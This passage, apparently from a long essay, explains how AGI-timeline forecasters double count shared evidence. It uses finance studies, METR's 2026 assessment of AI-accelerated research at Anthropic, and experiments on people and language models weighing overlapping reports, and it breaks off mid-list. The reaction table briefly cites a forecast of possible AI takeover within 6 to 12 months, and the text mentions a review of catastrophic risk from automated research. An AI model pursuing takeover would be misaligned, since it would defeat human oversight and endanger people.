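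Gilbert and colleagues examined 116 releases between 1997 and 2009, leaving out those that coincided with other major economic news. They defined a surprise as the difference between the index and the median of analysts' forecasts. Most of these forecasts probably dated from about a week earlier, before all the index's inputs were public. The table shows how S&P 500 futures, which track the share prices of large American companies, responded to a surprise of one standard deviation. The signs shown are for good news, and they reverse for bad news.

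| Period | Average price change |
|---|---|
| 24 hours before the release | +0.26% |
| First five minutes after it | +0.045% |
| From then until the close of the next day | −0.35% |

Over the whole period, the net change was indistinguishable from zero. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that some investors counted the same information twice. If investors had ignored the inputs and waited for the index, the price would also have risen on its release, but it would then have stayed up. The rise before the release was only weakly significant, but it fits a model in which better-informed traders buy early because they expect others to overreact. Someone who traded on the whole pattern would have earned about 8% a year before costs.

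### From share prices to timelines

These studies make it more plausible that people double count AI news, but their effect sizes don't apply to AI forecasts. A 0.35% price change can't be converted into a change in the probability of AGI by 2035. Market prices also combine the views of many traders, some of whom profit by betting against the others' mistakes, so an individual forecaster could overreact much more than the market does.

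Mistakes may also last longer in forecasting than in markets. The futures prices returned to their earlier level within two days, but a forecaster who moves her timeline too far after a launch may get no correction for years, since nobody will know the right answer until AGI arrives or fails to. So researchers cannot detect double counting in timelines by looking for a quick reversal, the way they do with market prices.

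A new ECI value also contains more new information than a new Leading Economic Index value, because few readers already know all the scores behind the ECI. Ignoring it completely would therefore waste information.

Investors sometimes make that opposite mistake too. *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, splits news into the part that a company's existing characteristics could have predicted and the remainder. The remainder predicts monthly returns more than twice as well as the raw news, and continues to do so for up to 18 months. This is partly because investors underreact to negative news and to news about quantities. The method loosely resembles a conditional likelihood ratio.

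### Reporting that adds evidence

Coverage adds evidence when a reporter finds something missing from earlier accounts. The Financial Times obtained OpenAI's investor documents, and in September Reuters obtained the prospectus that Anthropic had prepared for its stock market listing. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached about $65 billion by July, but the prospectus showed that its actual revenue for all of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, with a net loss of $42 billion. A reporter can also test a claim that others have repeated, as The Next Web did with the ARC-AGI-3 scores.

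Who stood to gain from a disclosure also matters. In late September OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. People who wanted the deal to succeed had a reason to disclose the more flattering of two revenue figures, and might have done so whether sales were growing quickly or slowly. The Journal's December story was awkward for OpenAI, and the company responded with a statement about advertising and cybersecurity that didn't dispute the figures.

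One article can contain both old and new evidence. The December story repeated that OpenAI had ended September at about $50 billion, which the Financial Times had reported in October and OpenAI's finance chief had since confirmed in an interview. The November figure and the missed internal target were new, so a forecaster who had followed the earlier reports needed to update only on those.

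## Statements and forecasts that rest on the same data

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters shortened their AGI timelines. Most were reacting to the same report, METR's assessment of Anthropic. A reader who treated each revision as independent evidence for earlier AGI would have counted that report several times. The revisions could still have added something to the report, because a knowledgeable person's opinion can contain evidence that her sources do not.

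### What a speaker adds

Suppose a forecaster has already updated on a new model's benchmark scores when a researcher who has seen the same scores announces that AGI is close. The researcher may have private information, such as results from a model her company has not released. She may also be a better judge of public information and have noticed something in the scores that the forecaster missed. But she may have reasons to make the claim that are unrelated to whether it is true, such as attracting investors and staff.

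An example with invented figures shows how much incentives matter. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a company's internal data show its research speeding up if AGI arrives by 2035, and a 40% chance if it arrives later. Seeing a speed-up in the data would then give a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of AGI by 2035. Outsiders see only the statements of an executive, who announces a speed-up 95% of the time when the data show one. If he would announce one only 10% of the time when the data don't, his announcement has a ratio of 1.77, which makes it nearly as strong as the data. If he would do so 70% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.13. A forecaster who started at 20% for AGI by 2035 would move to 31% in the first case and 22% in the second.

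### Own impressions and borrowed ones

In discussions of forecasting, an independent impression is what someone would believe from her own reading of the evidence, while an all-things-considered view also takes account of what other people believe. The all-things-considered view is usually the better guide for someone who can ask only one person, but it causes problems when a reader combines several people's views.

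Suppose Anna's own impression is that AGI will arrive in 2035, and Ben's is 2045. Anna publishes 2035. Ben respects her judgement, so he averages the two and publishes 2040. A reader who averages the published dates gets the middle of 2037, which gives Anna's impression three quarters of the weight. This is the same mistake as averaging the estimates of newspapers that have each already averaged in the agency's estimate, but it is harder to spot, because people rarely publish their own impression separately from what they took from others.

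A survey from October 2022 shows how concentrated such borrowing once was. In it, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people often discuss AI timelines, said whose views they deferred to. The most common answers were their own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecasting report in 2020. Anyone could take part, so the respondents may not have been typical even of those websites, and the survey predates ChatGPT. But a reader who collected timelines from that community in 2022 would have counted Cotra's report many times, even if nobody mentioned her.

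Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, states probabilities close to his own view to try to avoid deference cascades, in which people adopt a view because others hold it and their agreement then persuades still more people. This makes his numbers more useful to someone combining forecasts, but someone who wants only his best guess may prefer a number that gives more weight to other people's views.

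### One series behind several doubling times

Forecasters who never consult one another can still depend on the same measurements, and METR's time horizon is the clearest example. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox recommends METR's chart as the one indicator a busy policymaker should follow and notes that it is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR also noted that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this. In January 2026 METR released a new version with longer tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

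Other organisations then published their own figures. The AI Futures Project gave 4 to 4.5 months in April, the UK AI Security Institute gave 4.2 months in May, and Anthropic wrote "roughly every four months" in June. All three figures describe METR's measure, with the Institute's using the horizon at an 80% success rate. None comes from a separate set of tasks given to a separate set of models, so their agreement is not that of three separate findings.

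A new analysis of old data can still be useful because it can show whether the trend depends on the starting date, the success rate or the way the analyst fits the curve. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research, examined how much such choices affect the estimates and led to a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Doubling times calculated from the earlier values contained the same error, so agreement among them would not have revealed it.

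Some broader findings also include METR's series. Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four metrics and found strong evidence that it had on three: METR's time horizon, the ECI, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A forecaster who has already updated on METR's faster doubling time has therefore already counted one of the three. *METR Time Horizons* uses the current pace to infer a median of about three years until AGI. It relies on METR's series and checks it against the ECI, so it shares two of the three metrics with Epoch AI's finding.

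Forecasters can share a model as well as data. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published an eight-parameter timelines model that predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. It is a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. If the two forecasts agree, some of the agreement comes from their shared structure.

### The AI Futures Project's three anchors

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on coding uplift (how much AI increases programmers' output) and AI companies' revenue, as well as the time horizon.

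These three anchors seem at least partly separate. If METR found that its tasks were flawed, the horizon series would change, but programmers' reports and customers' payments would not. The anchors have also supported different conclusions. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that revenue seemed to be accelerating, while researchers had become noticeably more productive but probably not enough to speed up progress much. He added that the revenue acceleration came from Anthropic and might fade now that the company had caught up with OpenAI.

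Estimates of coding uplift have their own large sources of error. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because they were thinking of its earlier experiments, in which developers' impressions of their productivity differed from the measurements. People's reports about their own work can therefore depend on research they have read.

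Experiments have become difficult too. METR (2026) recruited 10 developers from its original study and 47 new ones, and paid them $50 an hour, but the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI tended to drop out of the sample. The true speed-up for those developers and tasks could be much higher than the measured one. This error is unrelated to the tasks METR uses to measure the time horizon.

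The anchors still have causes in common. One improved model can complete longer tasks, help programmers more and attract more customers, and much of Anthropic's revenue comes from programmers. Luck in one training run would therefore affect all three anchors. The forecasters must also decide what level of each quantity would mean that AI can automate research. If they are too optimistic about how easily skill at coding carries over to research, they will probably set all three levels too low. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, an illustrative figure that seems more plausible than zero, the three anchors would be equivalent to 1.5 independent signals.

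### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is based on evidence that outsiders had never seen. It examines how fast Anthropic's models are improving, how much of the improvement comes from using AI to do the research, and whether anything is likely to stop it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal benchmark scores, computing budgets, staff numbers, surveys and records of how much code the company wrote. Anthropic did not pay METR, but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

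The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which METR could apply to unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. It was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case some of the apparent acceleration would disappear, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

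Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, and some disagreed with each other. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. They saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said they had changed their minds about bottlenecks several times as they learned more.

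The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought in informal polls, and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

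The essay *My picture of the present in AI*, which predates the report, estimates that AI sped up engineering by a factor of 1.6 but overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2. Overall progress sped up less because engineering is just one part of research labour, experiments also need computing power, and better algorithms are only one source of better models. The estimate now looks low for Anthropic, but the same reasoning explains how a twelvefold claim about individuals could be consistent with a company moving twice as fast.

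METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but let METR state its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on hidden material. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, but accepted that outsiders would find METR's work harder to check.

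The redactions also make double counting harder to avoid. METR had access to Anthropic's staff surveys and its counts of merged code, and Anthropic had already published some figures of both kinds. A reader can't tell how much METR's conclusions depend on new kinds of hidden evidence and how much they depend on fuller versions of figures she has already counted. METR acknowledged that the public would find it hard to reconcile the hidden evidence with other sources, and would have to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

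### Who changed their minds, and why

Responses began within hours and continued over the following weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of them in his newsletter, thezvi. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made the largest documented change to a forecast. He moved his median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI system that could take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. His colleagues also came to expect such a system in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They gave a probability of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They named METR's report as their most important source.

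The table separates what each person took from the report from what he or she added.

| Person or group | Statement | Use of METR's report | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam McCandlish, Anthropic, 5 November | AI is speeding up research, by an uncertain amount | Says many of its conclusions match his own | Direct knowledge of Anthropic's data |
| Ajeya Cotra, METR | Anthropic has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold | Cites it | Anthropic's safety policy |
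| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | Biggest single source | Other trends, with less weight |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover in 6 to 12 months | thezvi describes his forecast as a response to it | His own analysis, in three days of talks |
| Benjamin Todd, writer on AI | Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 | Not needed for the calculation | Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads |

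McCandlish has the most private information, but METR had already examined much of it, and he works for Anthropic. His agreement mainly makes it less likely that METR misunderstood the data. Cotra did not work on the assessment, but her colleagues wrote it. She adds a comparison of METR's findings with a threshold in Anthropic's policy. Her view also overlaps with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment. In that review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

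Todd's extrapolation depends least on AECI, because it uses the share of research that Claude leads. According to thezvi, it suggests nearly full automation by the end of 2027, which Todd described as consistent with other methods. But the data on that share also come from Anthropic, and a burst of unusually good results there would raise both the company's benchmark scores and Claude's share of the work.

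The members of the AI Futures Project are experienced forecasters, so their reading of METR's report is some evidence. Their agreement with one another adds much less, because they work together and reacted to the same report.

### Was the report new evidence?

Mowshowitz updated only slightly, and asked what anyone had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. He thought that AI companies had already disclosed enough to justify most of what other people now believed, and that anyone who updated a lot in November had made a mistake earlier.

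The public record gives him considerable support. Anthropic's technical documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, and the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. It used the same company's index and many of the same models, so a forecaster who believed the 1.7 estimate should have expected something close to 1.9.

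Kwa (2026) had also tried, in July, to estimate the effect of AI at Anthropic from public information. He started from the company's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old and applied standard economic models of how coding contributes to research. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion, and doubling researchers' output need not double the rate of progress. Still, his calculation shows that a large speed-up was a serious possibility months before METR's report.

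People had good reasons to discount what Anthropic said about itself. When its employees reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what question the employees had answered and how long they had spent on it. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

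Outside access also revealed that a public statement about how much AI speeds up research had left out Anthropic's central estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Someone who read only the public version could have taken its wording to mean 1.3.

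METR's researchers had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to yield diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. Their finding of a speed-up is therefore less likely to reflect a wishful reading of the evidence. METR's dependence on AI companies for access gave it no obvious reason to overstate the speed-up, although CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes wider concern about developers' influence over such reviews.

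Both sides can be right about different readers. In the earlier example, an executive announces that his company's research is speeding up. Suppose an outside evaluator then inspects the data. The evaluator confirms a real speed-up 95% of the time, but also reports a speed-up 10% of the time when the data show none.

| Reader's view of the executive | Probability after his statement | Conditional likelihood ratio of the evaluator's report | Probability after the report |
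|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely exaggerates (10%) | 31% | 1.11 | 33% |
| Often exaggerates (70%) | 22% | 1.62 | 31% |

The reader who trusted the executive should update very little on the evaluator's report, while the one who distrusted him should update substantially, and they end up with similar estimates. Neither has counted the same evidence twice. Double counting would mean trusting the executive, moving to 31%, and then treating the evaluator's report as the first evidence of the speed-up.

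According to thezvi, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had given about a 4% chance to trends speeding up as they did. An event that unlikely can justify a large update. If a forecaster also gave the acceleration a 4% chance, and thinks it had a 20% chance of happening if automated research arrives in 2027, then seeing it should raise her probability of automated research that year from 10% to 50%. But Anthropic had partly disclosed the acceleration before November. She should make most of the update when she first has good reason to believe the acceleration happened, and only the rest when METR confirms it.

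METR's report did contain evidence that nobody could have got from the earlier disclosures. The clearest example is the scores of three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz conceded that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in the trend. These scores made that argument much harder to defend. METR's findings on compute and bottlenecks were also new, although METR was not confident about the bottlenecks.

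Someone who had accepted the 1.7 should therefore have updated a little on the 1.9 and somewhat more on the evidence about causes. A three-year change in the median, like Lifland's, is easier to justify for someone who had given the company's own claims little weight. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions but worried that some people had gone too far. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%.

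McCandlish announced that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of its speed of progress. That analysis will draw on much of the data METR examined, so a figure near 2 would add little for anyone who has already counted METR's. A figure of 1.3 would be more informative, because it would mean that the people who know the data best interpret it differently from METR.

### Records of real work

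Ramez Naam, a technology writer, raised a broader objection in September 2026, before METR's report appeared. He argued that the most influential charts of AI progress all rely on the same kind of data, and that records of real work conflict with them. For example, he interpreted models' results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat over the period when the charts showed progress.

The first half of the argument is largely correct. The time horizon, the ECI and AECI all depend on set tasks whose results are easy to check. The newsletter Understanding AI makes the same point about METR's tasks, which are better defined than much of what people do at work. If models improve faster on such tasks than on others, all three measures will overstate progress, even if they agree closely. METR accepted this for AECI and limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks.

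METR itself has found such a gap. In a study listed among its *Notes*, recent AI agents wrote code that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it. This is a reason to discount the level of a benchmark score, but it does not show that progress is slow, because the share of acceptable code could be rising as fast as the score.

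The second half is harder to settle, because some records of real work are consistent with the charts. Anthropic's count of merged code rose eightfold, although code is only an input to research, and a company can produce more of it without learning more. METR also cited evidence that growth in AECI had sometimes understated growth in models' practical effects, which is the opposite of Naam's concern. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster quoted by thezvi, pointed out that developers have stronger models than the public and run them with far more computing power. Work outside the companies could therefore look unchanged for some time after research inside them had sped up.

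That delay cannot explain flat results on research tasks inside OpenAI, if Naam read them correctly. The results could instead reflect the bottlenecks described in *My picture of the present in AI*, where faster coding leaves researchers waiting for experiments to finish. A record of completed research does not share the main weakness of AECI or the time horizon. For a forecaster who has already counted both, another year of data on research output, whether flat or rising, would add more information than another index built from test scores.

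## Experiments on how people and language models treat repeated evidence

Nobody knows exactly how far METR's report should have moved a forecaster's timeline, so it is hard to show that any particular forecaster double counted. Experimenters avoid this problem by creating the evidence themselves, calculating how far it should move an estimate, and comparing that with the estimates people give. In these experiments, many people double count even when they know that their information overlaps, but small changes to the task can almost eliminate the mistake.

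### Four computers and three intermediaries

The earlier example of an agency and three newspapers comes from an experiment in which Enke and Zimmermann asked participants at the University of Bonn, mostly students, to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Computer A represented the agency, and computers B, C and D supplied the newspapers' own estimates. Three more computers, called intermediaries, each published the average of A's estimate and one of the other three. One group saw A's estimate and the three averages, while a control group saw the four original estimates.

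Both groups had the same information, because anyone who sees A's estimate of 12 and an average of 10.5 can double the 10.5 and subtract 12 to recover B's estimate of 9. The best estimate was therefore 7.75 for both groups. Taking the averages at face value gives 9.88.

Each participant did ten tasks, with five minutes for each. They could earn up to €10 for the accuracy of one randomly chosen answer, and got nothing if it was off by 25% or more. Before starting, they all had to show that they understood the averaging by working out the intermediaries' reports from sample numbers.

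Enke and Zimmermann measured the mistake with a number called naïveté, written χ:

estimate = best estimate + 3/8 × χ × (A's number − average of B, C and D)

Someone who fully corrects for the overlap has a naïveté of 0, and someone who averages the visible numbers has a naïveté of 1. In the example, A's number is 5.67 above the average of the other three, so a naïveté of 1 puts the estimate about 2.13 above the best estimate of 7.75.

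At the normal rate of pay, the median naïveté was 0.68 in the group with overlapping reports and 0.05 in the control group. The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks. The table shows five of the tasks, including the exception, where the true number was 7,338. Its medians also include participants who did the tasks for triple pay.

| True number | Best estimate | Average of visible numbers | Median answer, control group | Median answer, overlapping reports |
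|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.75 | 9.88 | 8 | 9.1 |
| 250 | 260 | 219 | 260 | 250 |
| 7,338 | 8,605 | 9,277 | 9,000 | 9,153 |
| 10,000 | 7,232 | 4,888 | 7,232 | 6,200 |
| 46,422 | 38,911 | 25,625 | 38,886 | 30,277 |

Participants' typical naïveté clustered around two values, one near 0 and the other near 1, so the median of 0.68 does not mean that the typical participant corrected for about a third of the overlap. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most people either solve the problem or miss it almost entirely. The statistical model in their appendix, which sorts participants into two types, puts only 17% in the nearly rational group. The other 83% have an average naïveté of 0.79, but their answers vary widely, so this group may include people who usually corrected for the overlap and sometimes made large mistakes.

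With two clusters, a few people can move the median a long way. In a follow-up, participants did the same tasks but chose when to start after receiving the instructions, and their median naïveté was only 0.24. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that double counting is common than that its typical size is 0.68.

### What makes the mistake smaller

Enke and Zimmermann varied the task to find out why people made the mistake.

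| Version of the task | Median naïveté |
|---|---|
| Overlapping reports, normal pay | 0.68 |
| Overlapping reports, triple pay | 0.65 |
| Two computers, one intermediary | 0.00 |
| Two computers, three intermediaries | 0.25 |
| Overlapping and independent reports in alternating tasks | 0.02 |
| Hint to think about what the intermediaries do | 0.09 |
| Advice to work out the average of the computers' own estimates | 0.00 |

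Participants spent longer on the tasks when their pay was tripled but did no better, so laziness is unlikely to explain the double counting. Participants with better school grades and higher intelligence test scores double counted less.

The mistake disappeared when there were only two computers and one intermediary, but that version was very easy because the intermediary's report was itself the best estimate. The version with two computers and three intermediaries is more informative. If A's estimate is 12 and B's is 9, participants see 12, 10.5, 12 and 11.25. They can still copy the best estimate, 10.5, from one of the reports, yet average naïveté was 0.34 higher than with one intermediary. More reports made people double count more even though the arithmetic was no harder, and a model launch produces far more than four reports.

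In the alternating version, 47 participants did five tasks with overlapping reports and five with independent ones, and knew which kind each task was. This drew attention to the shared source without explaining how to correct for it. Median naïveté fell almost to zero, but the average fell only from 0.54 to about 0.29, so some participants still double counted.

In another version, the intermediaries multiplied the estimates of B, C and D by 1.5, and nearly everyone corrected for it. Overlap seems harder to notice than a distortion that affects each number separately.

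Experience didn't help much either. Enke and Zimmermann had 288 people trade in markets of four buyers and four sellers, where each asset's value was the unknown number. After each of the ten rounds, traders saw the true value and their own profit or loss. In markets with overlapping reports, prices were typically closer to the price that full double counting would produce than to the correct price, and they didn't improve over the ten rounds. Traders who double counted more earned less. Feedback from a single round can also mislead. When the true number was 10, the double-counted estimate of 9.88 was much closer to it than the best estimate of 7.75.

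Unlike AI forecasters, participants in these experiments gave a single estimate, not a probability or a statement of how sure they were. A's number is as likely to be too high as too low, so double counting it doesn't bias estimates in one direction over many tasks, but it does make them vary too much. Averaging the visible numbers gives A too much weight, so the result is only as accurate as an average of about 2.3 independent estimates, although the participant has four. When signals agree, as they often do after an AI launch, double counting can also make a forecaster much too confident, an effect that the participants' estimates don't measure.

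Second, participants knew exactly how the reports overlapped. Someone reading AI news has to find out how reports overlap, which probably makes double counting more common. In a more realistic test, people read newspaper reports of forecasts for German economic growth. One research institute had contributed to a joint forecast and also published a different forecast of its own. The answers again suggested double counting.

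### True and false consensus

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested something closer to ordinary reading. They wrote four articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving and one predicting that it would not. One group of 80 people read all five, each citing a different expert (a "true consensus"). A second group of 80 read the same five articles, except that the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert (a false consensus). A third group of 80 read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the economy would improve.

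People who read the true consensus gave ratings 15 points higher than people who read one article on each side, and those who read the false consensus gave ratings 13 points higher. Most participants could identify the experts the articles had cited, so poor memory doesn't explain the result. The table shows the same comparison for all five experiments. Its fourth row covers only people who had already said that a true consensus was more believable.

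| Experiment | Rise with true consensus | Rise with false consensus |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | 12 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, with sources recalled before rating | 14 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, people who preferred a true consensus | 20 | 14 |
| Reports of a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

Participants may have had a good reason to trust a source that was quoted repeatedly. Journalists choose whom to quote, so if four of them independently pick the same economist, she may be unusually well qualified. Yousif and colleagues raised this possibility and tried to reduce it in their second experiment by using essays by students, who had no expertise and could not have checked the claims. But the researchers concede that participants might have thought the students chose the most persuasive source available.

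This defence justifies some increase in confidence, as in the earlier example of the discerning editor. It explains less well why one source cited four times should be worth almost as much as four sources. But the experiment can't show how large the increase should have been because, unlike the Bonn tasks, it has no exact right answer. Four economists may also have studied the same data, in which case the true consensus contained less independent evidence than it seemed to.

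The fourth experiment is the most direct evidence that people fail to apply a principle they accept. Before reading the articles, half the participants said a true consensus was more believable, a third said both kinds were equally believable, and 16% chose the false one. Those who chose the true consensus still didn't rate the two kinds significantly differently, with a gap of 6 points. But this comparison involved only about 80 people, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests the real gap could be as large as 15 points. Some of these people may therefore have discounted the repetition without the experiment detecting it.

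The third experiment also showed a sign of partial discounting. After Yousif and colleagues removed the highest and lowest fifth of the ratings in each group, the false consensus was significantly less convincing than the true one, though still more convincing than one article on each side. They got the same result when they repeated the experiment.

People did much better with the bear reports. When several reports relied on one student's sighting, readers gave them little more weight than a single report. They could easily see that three more articles did not mean three more people had seen a bear. This is less obvious with economic forecasts, and AGI forecasts are probably more like those than like the bear reports. A reader may realise that ten articles about ARC Prize's test describe one test, but still treat ten opinions formed after reading its results as ten separate judgements.

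In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults judged 60 real-world claims after reading mock social media posts whose writers either disagreed, agreed independently or agreed because they shared sources. Almost all participants moved their beliefs toward the consensus, so the effect of apparent agreement is probably not due to a few easily influenced people. Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* describes work by Saoirse Connor Desai and her team at the University of New South Wales, who tested the illusion and found a way to help people avoid it. Together with the bear experiment, this suggests that people can learn to discount repetition, at least in some settings.

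### Language models and counting each source once

Shao and colleagues tested four commercial language models on 2,976 cases from the artificial world described earlier, where two sources each issue three yes-or-no reports. The models were Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. Each model had to give the probability that the hidden state was "yes". The prompt included the starting probability, the error rates and the source of every report, so the models had to weigh overlapping evidence but did not have to find the overlap themselves.

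Without further instructions, Opus and Sol gave almost exactly the correct probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. When three reports were perfect copies and should have counted as one, it gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports. It also gave three independent reports the weight of 3.9, so part of its error came from overweighting evidence in general. Luna gave the reports too little weight, and its most common answer was the starting probability.

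Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. The table shows the typical error in percentage points, calculated from their results the same way as in the earlier comparison of rules. A dependence of 0 means the reports are independent, and 1 means they are copies.

| Model and prompt | Dependence 0 | Dependence 0.3 | Dependence 0.6 | Dependence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
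| Opus and Sol, no instruction | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 0 |
| Opus and Sol, count each source once | 21 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Haiku, no instruction | 12 | 14 | 15 | 18 |
| Haiku, count each source once | 21 | 16 | 11 | 3 |

Opus and Sol did worse with the instruction because they followed it. The reports in this case share a source, but the source is always right and each report errs independently, so there is no shared mistake to correct for. If the starting probability is 50% and all six reports are "yes", the correct answer is 98%. A model that counts only one report from each source ignores four of the six and answers 78%.

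If the reports are copies, the correct answer is 78%. Opus and Sol give that answer with or without the instruction, while Haiku's usual weighting would produce about 97%, so the instruction helped Haiku a great deal. When the reports were independent, the instruction hurt Haiku, because ignoring the extra evidence caused a larger error than the one Haiku had been making.

Luna's typical error on independent reports fell from 28 to 25 points, even though it gave the instructed answer in only 165 of 744 cases. In 164 of those, that answer was also the starting probability. Luna seems to have improved because the instruction made it respond more to the reports, not because it counted them correctly. At the other levels of dependence, its improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

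Shao and colleagues tried a gentler instruction, telling the models that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. No model did noticeably worse at any level of dependence. But the instruction helped Haiku little with copies, removing less than a tenth as much squared error as counting each source once.

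Opus and Sol also recognised repetition in different words. Shao and colleagues replaced one report with either a new report, an exact copy or a paraphrase. Both models updated by the correct amount on the new report and treated the copy and the paraphrase almost identically. Many human readers find it hard to recognise reworded repetition, as the finance professionals did with recombined headlines.

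These results don't show that the best models can weigh real news this accurately, because nobody can supply exact figures for the error rates and dependence of the articles, forecasts and benchmark scores that follow an AI launch. In a later exploratory test, Shao and colleagues withheld the exact error rates and described the dependence in words, as one of four levels. Opus then matched the answer that the full information would have justified in 319 of 998 cases, and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when they had the figures.

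When Shao and colleagues told the models not to show their reasoning, Haiku's nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. They ran this test at a different time from the main one, so the instruction may not be the only cause of the drop.

Shao and colleagues review other studies from 2026 that found similar problems in more realistic settings. Krishna and colleagues found that models checking medical claims gave too much weight to several pieces of evidence from the same trial. The models could recognise that the evidence was related and still fail to adjust for this, as some of Yousif and colleagues' participants may have done. Zhang and colleagues also found that models could identify cues about where evidence came from without using them properly.

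Models can also discount evidence too much. Gao and colleagues found that adding statements about sources could make models respond slightly less to documents that were distinct. Kawada and Kellis found that the same evidence could improve a weaker model's answers and worsen a stronger model's.

Asking several models may not give you independent opinions. Shao and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies and have different designs. If three chatbots read the same reports about a launch and give similar timelines, they may all have made the same mistake.

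## How to make one update for one advance

Unlike the language models in the experiment by Shao and colleagues, a forecaster reading about a model launch has no exact error rates, so she has to estimate how much each signal adds to the ones before it. If she writes her estimates down, she can see what she has already counted and correct one number without starting again.

### The procedure

1. List the signals. Give each one a date, the name of whoever published it first and the evidence behind it.
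2. Group the signals that share a cause, such as the same model, test or informant.
3. Update on the most informative signal in the group. This is usually a direct measurement that few people expected.
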